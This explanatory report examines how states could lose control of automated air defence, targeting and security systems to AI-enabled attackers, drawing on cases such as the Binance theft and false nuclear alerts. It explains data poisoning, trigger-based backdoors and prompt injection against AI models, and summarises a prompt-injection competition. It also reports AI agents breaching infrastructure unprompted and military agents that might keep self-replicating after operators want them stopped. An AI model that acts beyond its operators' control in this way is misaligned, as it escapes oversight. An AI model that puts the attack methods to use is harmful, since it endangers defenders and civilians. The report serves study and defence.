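# How states could lose control of automated defence and security systems to AI-enabled attackers

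## What does it mean for a state to lose control of its own security systems?

A state guards its territory and people with weapons, sensors, communication networks and databases, and software now does part of the work in many of them. It sorts radar returns, matches number plates against watch lists, proposes targets and, in some air defences, launches interceptors. An automated defence asset is a weapon, sensor or security system that carries out part of its task without a human decision at each step. A state can lose control of such an asset through a fault, a broken radio link, a crew that stops obeying or an attacker who breaks into its computers. These attackers increasingly use AI, and the systems they attack increasingly run on it.

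In a hypothetical case, a small country keeps an air-defence battery near its border, with a radar, several missile launchers, and a cabin for the crew and computer. Normally the crew approves every shot. If many missiles come at once, the crew can set the battery to automatic, and the software then fires at anything that matches its description of an incoming missile unless someone stops it in time. One night, intruders break into the battery's computer. Any unauthorised access to a system by an outsider is a compromise, whatever the outsider then does with it.

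Intruders who get into an air-defence battery's computers may only watch. A few months of copied radar pictures would show them which valleys the radar cannot see into and when the crew changes shift. That would be valuable to an air force planning a raid, but its owner would still control the battery. The intruders may instead switch the battery off during a raid. They may leave it running and feed it false information, so that a bomber shows up as a scheduled airliner, or an airliner as a bomber. Or they may take command of the launchers and fire them.

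A compromise counts as a takeover only if the attacker can give the system orders that it obeys. Switching the battery off or deceiving it is also a loss of control, because the ministry that owns the battery can no longer rely on it to defend the border. Spying is not in itself a loss of control, but it can lead to one. Once the ministry finds the intruders, its officers have to work out whether people who could read the radar picture could also have altered it. Until they know, they may well keep the battery out of service, even if the intruders altered nothing.

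Deceiving an air-defence battery is harder to distinguish from commanding it when the battery is set to fire automatically. Intruders who add a false missile to the radar picture can make the battery fire without sending it an order. But the battery is still following its owner's rules, and a crew that learns the picture is false can hold fire or return to approving each shot by hand. Intruders who command the launchers don't need to fool the crew or satisfy the rules.

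### The chain from sensor to weapon

Command and control is the people, rules and communications through which a state directs its forces and weapons. At the battery, it works as a chain. The radar (the sensor) detects an object, and the software and crew decide what it is and whether the rules allow them to shoot. A communication link carries the order to the launcher, which fires the missile (the weapon). The link also carries reports up to headquarters and instructions back down. What intruders can do depends largely on where they are in the chain. Intruders in the radar can blind or deceive the battery. Those on the communication link can block messages and perhaps forge them. Those inside the decision software may be able to cause all four outcomes.

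*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control in general in a very similar way, as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention that has to keep running until the system reaches its goal. It lists ways the loop can fail that also occur in air defence. Sensors distort or lag, decision-makers freeze or work from corrupted data, and the right action comes at the wrong moment. All of these failures can happen without an intruder, and a radar picture that arrives ten seconds late does the same harm whether the delay was caused by a hacker or a worn cable.

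Whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant and at what level. If an intrusion stops one air-defence battery from working but a neighbouring battery covers the same airspace, the crew has lost control of its weapon but the air force still controls the border. The same intrusion can therefore be a nuisance for a state with overlapping batteries and a disaster for a state with only one.

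### Three uses of "loss of control"

In writing on AI, "loss of control" usually means losing control of the AI itself. Chin and colleagues quote Somani and colleagues (2025), who define loss-of-control scenarios as cases where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI". They group this definition with Bengio and colleagues' (2026) description of AI systems that operate outside human control. Stix and colleagues (2025) argue that no existing definition is precise enough to act on, and propose sorting cases by severity and duration. This approach also works well for weapons, since losing one radar for ten minutes is very different from losing a national warning network for a week.

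Weapons custodians use "loss of control" in a plainer sense, in which control means custody of the weapon by authorised people and no one else. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, lists preventing "loss of control" among its security objectives, next to denying unauthorised access. It instructs guards to regain control at once if they fail to keep intruders out.

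Chin and colleagues themselves favour a broader definition than either, in which control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption is enough. Likewise, a human attacker who switches off the battery takes control away from the state without gaining any.

Their full definition is too broad for this report, though. It requires a system to have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, so a battery that runs out of missiles and lets the last bombers through would count as a loss of control, though most soldiers would call that a defeat. From here on, loss of control means a state's inability to direct, stop or rely on its own system, whether or not anyone else directs it. This includes a battery that intruders have switched off, deceived or taken over, and one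 that its own crew can no longer stop. It excludes a battery that worked as directed but was defeated.

### Always and never

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Nuclear Weapons Mission*, American nuclear weapons may lie dormant for up to 30 years and must still be available immediately. Under the always/never requirement, they must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never detonate without that order. The same requirement can be applied to any weapon. For example, an air defence battery must always shoot down an incoming missile and never an airliner.

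The two halves of control conflict. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who has studied nuclear command for decades, explained why to the US Senate in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017). A president who fears that a surprise attack will kill the national leadership before it can give an order could thwart such an attack by authorising lower-ranking officers in advance to fire. That would also raise the chance that one of them fires without permission or in confusion. Tighter rules are meant to reduce that risk, but they may cause the weapon to "fail impotent", in Feaver's phrase, when the country needs it. He warns that they may not make it safer either, because subordinates who find the controls too cumbersome to do their jobs invent work-arounds that their superiors may not know about.

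An automatic mode gives software the same sort of advance authority. One chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict* compares early nuclear policy with defence against cyberattack, where defenders may also need permission in advance to act quickly enough. The drawback, according to the chapter, is that leaders authorise military action "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used". An intruder could exploit this in the invented battery. If the launchers need a confirming signal from headquarters for every shot, cutting the link disables the battery. If they can fire without one, cutting the link stops headquarters from calling them back. Engineers call a design fail-safe if it stops acting when command is lost and fail-deadly if it acts anyway, and an attacker who knows which one he faces can plan around it.

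Officials assess "always" and "never" separately. For "always", US Strategic Command calculates the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and carry out every step it calls for, as the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes. For "never", the Department of Defense requires the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to stay below one in a billion over a weapon's life in ordinary conditions, and below one in a million per accident.

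Those numbers are impressive, but they cover only lightning, fires, crashes and component failures. An attacker looks for the weak point, and nobody can put a comparable number on that risk. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order from August, includes among its aims separate requirements for resilience "against subversion attempts". Safeguards that protect against both accidents and subversion, such as locks that need a code, are a separate subject.

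### What software does in 2026

The number of autonomous weapons in existence depends on the definition. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines have met this definition for decades. The British defence ministry formerly reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent", which allowed it to state that it possessed no fully autonomous weapons. Outsiders can learn very little from such a denial about how many automated defence assets a country runs.

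Militaries automated air defence early because crews have so little time to react. The American Patriot missile system and the Phalanx gun on warships both have automatic modes that people supervise. Software for finding targets came later. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in large amounts of battlefield data, and Palantir later took it over. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* reports that its successor, the Maven Smart System, has become a central part of NATO's intelligence and surveillance work. The same survey describes Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to find targets, and Palantir's MetaConstellation, which helped Ukraine locate Russian troops during the liberation of Kherson. These targeting systems shape what a commander sees before deciding but don't launch weapons,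 so the danger they add is mostly that an attacker could use them to deceive the commander.

Police and border forces have automated detection but still rely on officers to respond. Cameras read number plates, face-recognition software compares travellers with a watch list, and the system alerts a patrol when it finds a match. If an intruder deletes a name from the list, the system shows no sign of a fault, and the wanted person can walk through the gate.

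The newest layer is AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, sets up seven flagship projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop agents for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

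The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, is more modest. It describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, and officials state that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Both descriptions can be true if "execution" means helping a human who decides. Even so, an attacker would have much to gain from deceiving an agent that reads many systems and summarises them for a commander in seconds.

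In the memorandum, Hegseth also openly favours speed over caution. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system pursues what its users intend. He wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He lists security authorisations, testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and a monthly board may waive any requirement not set by statute. He also requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", the kind of term at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. In always/never terms, this leans towards "always". However, the memorandum also asks for agent development that is secure as well as rapid, and the department promises rigorous testing of Agent Network.

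The Pentagon also asked for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for fiscal year 2027, up from the roughly $226 million the group had previously received, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across all the services. The war in Ukraine strongly influenced the decision. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties there, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

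The target date for the new U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command is 1 October 2027, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Until then the command "remains a concept", according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president could create it under existing law, but the budget and buying powers Hegseth described may need legislation. A smaller body with the same name already exists, which U.S. Southern Command announced in April in *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Army's acting secretary has already ordered priority for autonomous artillery and missiles, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems, among others, with fielding no later than fiscal 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

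Most of this evidence is American because the United States publishes its plans and budgets. The Belfer Center notes that China has made adopting AI an official part of modernising its military by 2035, and Chinese law requires companies to help state security bodies on request. It is harder to tell how much AI China has fielded.

### People who attack with AI, and AI that attacks

An AI-enabled attacker is a person, group or state that uses AI to carry out some or most of an intrusion. The US Army wants to be one, and its cyber command has a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, which the news site The Intercept uncovered in documents for contractors. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, the programme is to produce agents that enter an enemy network, find a target, copy themselves onto nearby devices and then erase themselves. The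 agents must work "with minimal human oversight". Operators can still set in advance what and where to attack, so the Army is the attacker, however little it supervises the agents afterwards.

A state has to respond differently when nobody ordered the attack. Help Net Security reports that in 2026, AI agents with no instruction to attack anything breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and broke into Australian government computers. A victim can threaten a hostile state, bargain with it or strike back, but if the attacker is an agent that was doing some other job, the victim has to find whoever runs it and hope they can stop it.

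ECHOTRIBBLE could end up somewhere in between. Experts warned The Intercept that such agents might pass through civilian networks, like a water utility's, on the way to their target. If an agent kept copying itself there after its operators wanted it to stop, the Army would have lost control of its own weapon while attacking someone else. It is not publicly known whether the programme has produced a working tool.

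## How can a break-in turn into command of a weapon or security system?

Attackers who hack into a defence ministry usually start with something connected to the internet, such as an officer's email account or a contractor's laptop. From there they can read documents, steal passwords and wipe computers. They still can't fire the missiles of the invented air-defence battery, because they must get past several more obstacles before they can send an order that a launcher will carry out.

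The battery's computers run on a separate network with no connection to the office, so the intruders have to wait for something that is carried between the two, such as a technician's laptop or a memory stick with new software. The launcher also uses purpose-built controllers and message formats that few outsiders have seen, and intruders who have never handled such equipment are more likely to crash it than to command it. The launcher ignores any order that doesn't carry proof of who sent it. The crew also approves each shot, and an officer at headquarters who hears of a launch that nobody ordered will call to check.

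All of these obstacles can fail. Attackers can understand commercial parts more easily than purpose-built ones, automatic mode removes the need for the crew's approval, and official testers have got past such protections on real weapons. Intruders who get through can override the owner's control through the communication link, the sensor data, the software and its updates, the operators and their credentials, or an AI model inside the system. Depending on which of these they compromise, they can watch the battery, disable it, deceive it or command it.

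### The communication link

Radio signals reach anyone within range, so attackers can interfere with a radio link without breaking into anything. Jamming blocks orders and reports, which stops a fail-safe battery from firing but not a fail-deadly one. Attackers can also spy on the battery by listening to the link, unless its owner encrypts the traffic. If the battery accepted forged orders, attackers could command it.

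Authentication is the main protection against forged orders. The sender's equipment combines each order with a secret key to produce a short code. The launcher holds a matching key, computes the code again and ignores the order if the two codes differ. A counter in each order stops attackers from recording a genuine order and playing it back later. A random guess at a 128-bit code succeeds about once in 3 × 10^38 tries, so serious attackers look instead for an old link that its owner never protected. They may also go after the equipment that holds the key, because authentication proves only that an order came from that equipment, not who was using it.

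### The sensor data

Attackers who control what the radar reports can deceive the battery and, in automatic mode, make it fire. But they can't choose any target they like. To bring down an airliner, they would need a real airliner in range and radar data that makes it look hostile.

Crews normally guard against false data by checking a second source that the attackers don't control, such as a neighbouring battery's radar, the flight schedule or a radio call to the aircraft. The sources have to be independent. Airliners broadcast their position and identity in a format that does not authenticate the sender, so ten receivers that pick up the same false broadcast provide no more confirmation than one.

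False data can also affect systems far from the sensor where it started. Saltini (2024) warns in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* that surveillance systems feed information into NC3, the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. If attackers compromise such a feed, leaders might believe an attack is coming even though nobody has broken into the nuclear systems themselves.

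### The software and its updates

An attacker who changes the battery's software can cause any of the four outcomes in every battery that installs the same update. To prevent this, the manufacturer signs each update with a private key, and the battery rejects any update with a missing or wrong signature. This stops an attacker who swaps the file on its way to the battery, but not one who alters the code at the manufacturer before it is signed.

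The US Department of Defense puts suppliers first in its list of threats to AI systems. Its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) warns that attackers may compromise hardware, data, software or the AI model itself before the military receives it. Sometimes they will also need a second way in to use what they planted. The guide tells buyers to demand evidence of where components came from, a list of the software inside each product, code reviews, and tests under realistic attack.

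### The operators and their credentials

The most direct way for attackers to take over a system is to steal an operator's password and gain the use of his computer. The orders they send can then pass every technical check, because they differ from genuine orders only in who is giving them. Owners guard against this by requiring two people for dangerous actions, giving each account only the permissions its holder needs, and demanding a physical token or presence in the cabin. Feaver's warning about cumbersome controls suggests that a crew that finds these measures tiresome may end up sharing one login.

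Cryptocurrency thefts give some idea of how much attackers favour people over code. The analysis company TRM Labs attributes 100 such thefts since 2022 to North Korea, according to *Hakeri tokom ove godine ukrali 8,7 milijardi dolara u kriptovalutama* (2026) in Forbes' Bosnian edition. Only 13 of them exploited flaws in program code, and those brought in about 1% of the stolen value. Most of the money came from compromising the systems that approve transactions. These figures suggest that strong code shifts the attack to whoever is allowed to use it, though they don't carry over directly to missile batteries, because thieves naturally choose wallets they can reach from the internet.

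### The AI model

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule for recognising a missile. An AI model instead acquires its rule through training, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's answers match a large set of examples. Because the rule is contained in those numbers, attackers can change how the system behaves without altering its code, and an inspector who looks at the numbers will struggle to detect the change.

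*AI and International Security*, by Ioana Puscas of the UN's disarmament research institute, treats a model's built-in limitations as safety problems and deliberate attempts to disrupt how it learns or acts as cybersecurity problems. In practice the two overlap, since an attacker may be able to exploit a model that accidentally mistakes a flock of birds for a drone by causing the same mistake on purpose.

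**Data poisoning** is tampering with the material a model learns from. The DoD guide describes three ways to do it: adding false examples to the training data, altering existing examples or their labels, and changing the learning process or the model directly. Saltini describes military consequences ranging from missed targets to friendly forces being classified as hostile. Clumsy poisoning makes a model worse at everything, so ordinary testing will catch it.

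A **backdoor** is much harder to catch. It is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model, usually by poisoning, and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker could add a few hundred records to the training data for the battery's software, all showing aircraft with one unusual radar signature and all labelled friendly. Testers unaware of this signature would find nothing wrong with the model, but it would label as friendly a bomber with equipment that produced the signature. The guide says such weaknesses "may not be easily detectable".

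An attacker who uses a backdoor must reach the training data or the model long before he needs the result, and afterwards he can only trigger what he planted, not control the battery at will. Most defences also apply before deployment. Developers can record where data came from, restrict who can change it and monitor the training. They can then take a digital fingerprint of the finished model, which reveals any later change but not earlier poisoning. A model that keeps learning in service gives attackers a second chance, and the guide lists continued training after deployment as a separate threat.

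**Adversarial inputs** are inputs altered so that an untouched model misclassifies them. The guide calls these evasion attacks. A model classifies inputs by drawing boundaries between categories, and an attacker who knows roughly where a boundary lies can push an object across it with changes that a person would ignore. Saltini's example is drone imagery modified to disguise a mobile missile launcher. This deception may not require a break-in if the attacker can alter the object itself. Attackers may query a model repeatedly and use its answers to build a substitute on which to practise the attack. The guide lists both steps among the threats to systems in use.

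Adversarial inputs are less reliable outdoors. A painted pattern has to work from different distances and angles, in rain and at dusk, and a radar or heat sensor won't detect the paint. However, Saltini points out that making a model harder to fool often lowers its performance, and fixing one weakness may make another worse. She also argues that attacking these systems often takes less skill than building them. Her argument is convincing for a commercial model that anyone can download and study, but less so for a classified radar model that the attacker has never seen.

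**Prompt injection** is an attack on language models, the type of model inside most AI agents. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart, so attackers can hide instructions in an email, a web page or an intelligence report that the model will read. If the model only writes summaries, attackers can use them to mislead its readers. If it can also use tools, attackers may be able to make it do anything its permissions allow. Prompt injection is the only attack on a model that can lead to a takeover without a stolen password.

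### How often hidden instructions work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to plant instructions that would make AI agents take a specific harmful action in each of 41 scenarios. The agents sorted email, worked on program code or clicked through websites. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an assistant that was checking for urgent messages to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

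Participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. All 13 models sometimes failed, including Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5%. Agents that worked through tools, such as those for shopping or home automation, failed almost twice as often as programming agents (4.8% against 2.5%).

The deadline scenario is the worrying one for a commander who relies on an agent's summary. On the battlefield, an agent might read and file a report of troop movements but never mention it. However, no participant attacked a military system, and attacking was easier in the competition than it would be in a war, because participants could see the conversation into which they were inserting text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, in which the attacker gets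 a single message and can't respond to what the agent does next. They did not test longer exchanges, which might favour the attacker.

The models also date from late 2025. To see how well attacks transfer, the team reran 2,679 successful ones against 15 models. They worked 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models may well be more resistant. But the team cites 2025 work in which attackers who adapted their methods easily got past defences that had a reported failure rate of zero, so a model's resistance to known attacks is weak evidence that it will resist future ones.

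The reruns also showed that the models share weaknesses. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on all the others. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A defence ministry that runs two agents from different companies, so that each can check the other, may therefore get much less protection than two independent checks would provide.

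Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist attacks is not enough, and that designers must also restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from its decisions. The DoD guide similarly places many of its protections in the computers around the model. It covers weapons, including autonomous vehicles, as one of several uses of AI. The system that hosts a model requires a security authorisation, but the model itself needs only a cybersecurity assessment, which goes into the authorisation file. Adding a model to an approved system typically does not reopen the approval.

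The guide lets individual officials accept a serious flaw that nobody can fix before deployment, or accept that nobody will monitor a system, so long as they document and justify the decision. It does not apply to systems already in operation, although it encourages their owners to use it when they upgrade. It also says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence about a model is enough. That question matters more now that Hegseth wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of release. An assessment done within a month could check the software around a model fairly well, but it would have little chance of finding a backdoor.

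### A hijacked AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames North Korean hackers, and North Korea denies it. Like a launcher, an exchange's wallet acts only on orders that carry a valid cryptographic signature.

The attack had started in June. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that an engineer on the wallet team wanted to install an AI coding tool and, after an internet search, downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. By then the attackers had learned his role and his colleagues' names, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). In September another employee,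 who was looking for a new job, met the supposed chief executive of a fake company and downloaded a coding exercise containing malicious software onto a work computer.

On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet engineers' computers. On one of these they found permission to install software close to the wallets. Nine days later, they used that permission and stolen credentials to run a script that started the theft. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the first 233 million units of one currency left in four minutes. Binance halted withdrawals, but the transfers continued, and its staff had to invent a procedure for revoking the attackers' authorisations during the theft. The last transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

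Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals, as Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi noted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), so the attackers didn't need to steal the wallets' secret keys. Once attackers control software that is allowed to sign, he said, "it doesn't really matter if the key itself is secure". Similarly, a launcher that checks every order would still carry out an attacker's orders if the attacker controlled the headquarters computer that sends them.

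It is less clear how much the AI tool mattered. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, drew attention to the tool because most discussion concerns AI that attackers bring with them, not AI that the victim has already installed. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, he added that the other steps needed no language model. They relied on a fake recruiter, infected files, reused credentials and overly broad permissions. The Straits Times' account does not make clear whether the attackers planted instructions in the tool or simply used it as the employee could have. If they simply used it, the tool was a shortcut between colleagues' computers, and they might have found another. The theft is strong evidence that attackers can exploit operators and credentials,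 but weaker evidence that they can attack AI models.

### Many attempts and shared barriers

Binance had layers of protection, and an attacker's chance of getting past all of them was supposed to be the product of the chances of getting past each one. Suppose an attacker has to get past three barriers to command the battery. The separate network fails to stop him with probability 0.2, the signature check on updates with probability 0.1, and the crew with probability 0.05. If the barriers fail independently, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

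If a defence stops 99.9% of attempts, the chance that it stops all of 1,000 independent attempts is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. AI makes attempts cheaper, so attackers are more likely to make that many.

The calculation changes if attempts are not independent. Suppose the last barrier is checking software instead of a crew. The software behaves the same way every time, so if it has no hole that the attacker can use, repeated attempts will never succeed. If the chance of a hole is 5%, the attacker's total chance of success cannot exceed 5%, regardless of the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding when the hole exists, 1,000 attempts would bring the total very close to 5%.

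A shared barrier may be less useful to the defender than it appears from these numbers if an attacker makes one attempt on each of 1,000 armed drones that all run the same checking software.

| 1,000 drones, one attempt on each | Last barrier fails separately for each drone | Last barrier is the same software in every drone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one | 63% | 5% |
| Average number lost | 1 | 1 |
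| Chance of losing ten or more | about 1 in 9 million | about 5% |

The average loss is the same, but with separate barriers the state will probably lose a drone or two, which is a minor loss. With shared software it will probably lose none, but it has a one-in-twenty chance of losing about 20 at once, and the attacker can then try again on the rest.

The competition results fall somewhere between the two columns. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, as they would if each attempt had its own small chance of working. Yet attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues scored. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, and participants had spread their 12,000 attempts evenly, only about seven scenarios would have had no successful attack, but 24 had none. Participants chose their own scenarios, so some of the 24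 may have had few attackers, but persistence probably helped in some scenarios and was close to useless in others.

Barriers can also share a weakness, which is worse for the defender. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.1 by 0.05 is valid only if getting past the network doesn't help the attacker with the update key or the crew. If the same maintenance laptop connects to the network, holds the signing key and displays the crew's orders, whoever controls it has passed all three barriers. The chance per attempt is then 0.2 instead of 0.001, which is 200 times higher. The security consultant Christian Haschek described the Binance theft in a similar way in KBC's *AI could increase cyber-heists, experts warn*. Exchanges require several approvals and keep keys in special hardware, but he said a single hijacked laptop was apparently all the attacker needed to get transactions signed.

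## How have states lost command of their forces without any hacker?

Safeguards can also fail together without an attack. Over roughly the past sixty years, states have lost control of warning computers, air defences and nuclear missiles because of faulty chips, misread screens, mistaken commands and, in one case, a coup. Investigators have reconstructed several of these failures almost minute by minute.

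### False warnings of a nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979 a large Soviet missile attack appeared on the screens of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for such attacks. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, traces the false warning to attack-simulation software that staff were using to test NORAD's computers. The simulation somehow got into the live display. It also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The alarm lasted about six minutes, until officers checked the satellites and radars and found that they had detected no missiles.

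A NORAD review board (1980) spent four months looking for the cause of the alarm, but the commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Congress's auditor, GAO, blamed poor planning and management. The Air Force had accepted a deficient computer system only two months before the alarm.

The 1980 fault was in the messages NORAD sent to other command posts. NORAD transmitted continuously so that each post could tell its line was working, and the fields for the number of missiles normally contained zeros. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, found that a faulty chip had randomly replaced some zeros with the digit 2. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and then 200. SAC told its bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes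 after the first false display, the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles, and an airborne command post in the Pacific later took off.

SAC stood its crews down after 33 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. The same fault had appeared for six seconds on 28 May. It came back for 17 minutes on 6 June, despite a program NORAD had installed to catch a repeat.

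Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the warnings of 3 June were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't change as they would in a real attack, and different posts had different numbers. The officers also had plenty of practice, since in 1979 they had held 1,544 routine conferences about odd readings and 78 more about possible threats. The senators concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war. But Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", and he wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms would not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

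In the best-known story from these alarms, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a 3 a.m. call saying that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming. A minute before he planned to call the president, he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better because the November alarm came mid-morning in Washington.

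Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the bunker that received the satellite data, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He distrusted the new system and doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. Ground radars should have picked up the missiles within about a quarter of an hour, but they detected none. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust.

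The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits Petrov alone with stopping a retaliatory launch. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, disputes this, arguing that Soviet commanders would not have launched on satellite data alone. Podvig's version is more reassuring because it means the Soviet system did not depend entirely on one sceptical officer.

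### Crews and their machines

People who work with a machine that is usually right tend to accept its output without checking, which psychologists call automation bias. They may act on a wrong alert that their own instruments contradict, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors in a simulated flight task in 1999. When the automated aid failed, people who had it did worse than people who had only the gauges.

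Patriot air-defence units killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the software had falsely detected a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer had ordered only that the launchers be made ready, but they fired because they were in automatic mode.

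In both cases the crews learned of the mistake only after the aircraft was down. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. That trust would be sensible during a heavy missile attack, but the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the main phase of the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine genuine ones, and a crew that trusted every alert would be wrong almost a third of the time.

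On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Writers on automation often mention the case together with the Patriot, but the ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing on a normal route, while crew members called out that it was descending towards them. The display gave the altitude as a number, so the operator had to work out whether it was rising or falling. The Navy's investigators put the error down to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, similarly reports that investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel.

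USS Vincennes fired on Flight 655 about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft to be no threat, but nobody stopped the Vincennes. Its crew would have done better to trust their machine more, so a rule that crews should be sceptical of software would have helped the Patriot units but not Flight 655.

### The school in Minab

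The dispute over Minab, a town in southern Iran, also centres on automation bias. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school there. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed it as one. According to Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon investigation, as told in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), an analyst recorded changes at the site as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

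The war's planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, and some staff at US Central Command relied on it to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not do so, according to officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven reduced to minutes much of the checking that used to take staff hours. The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had not reviewed the site. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

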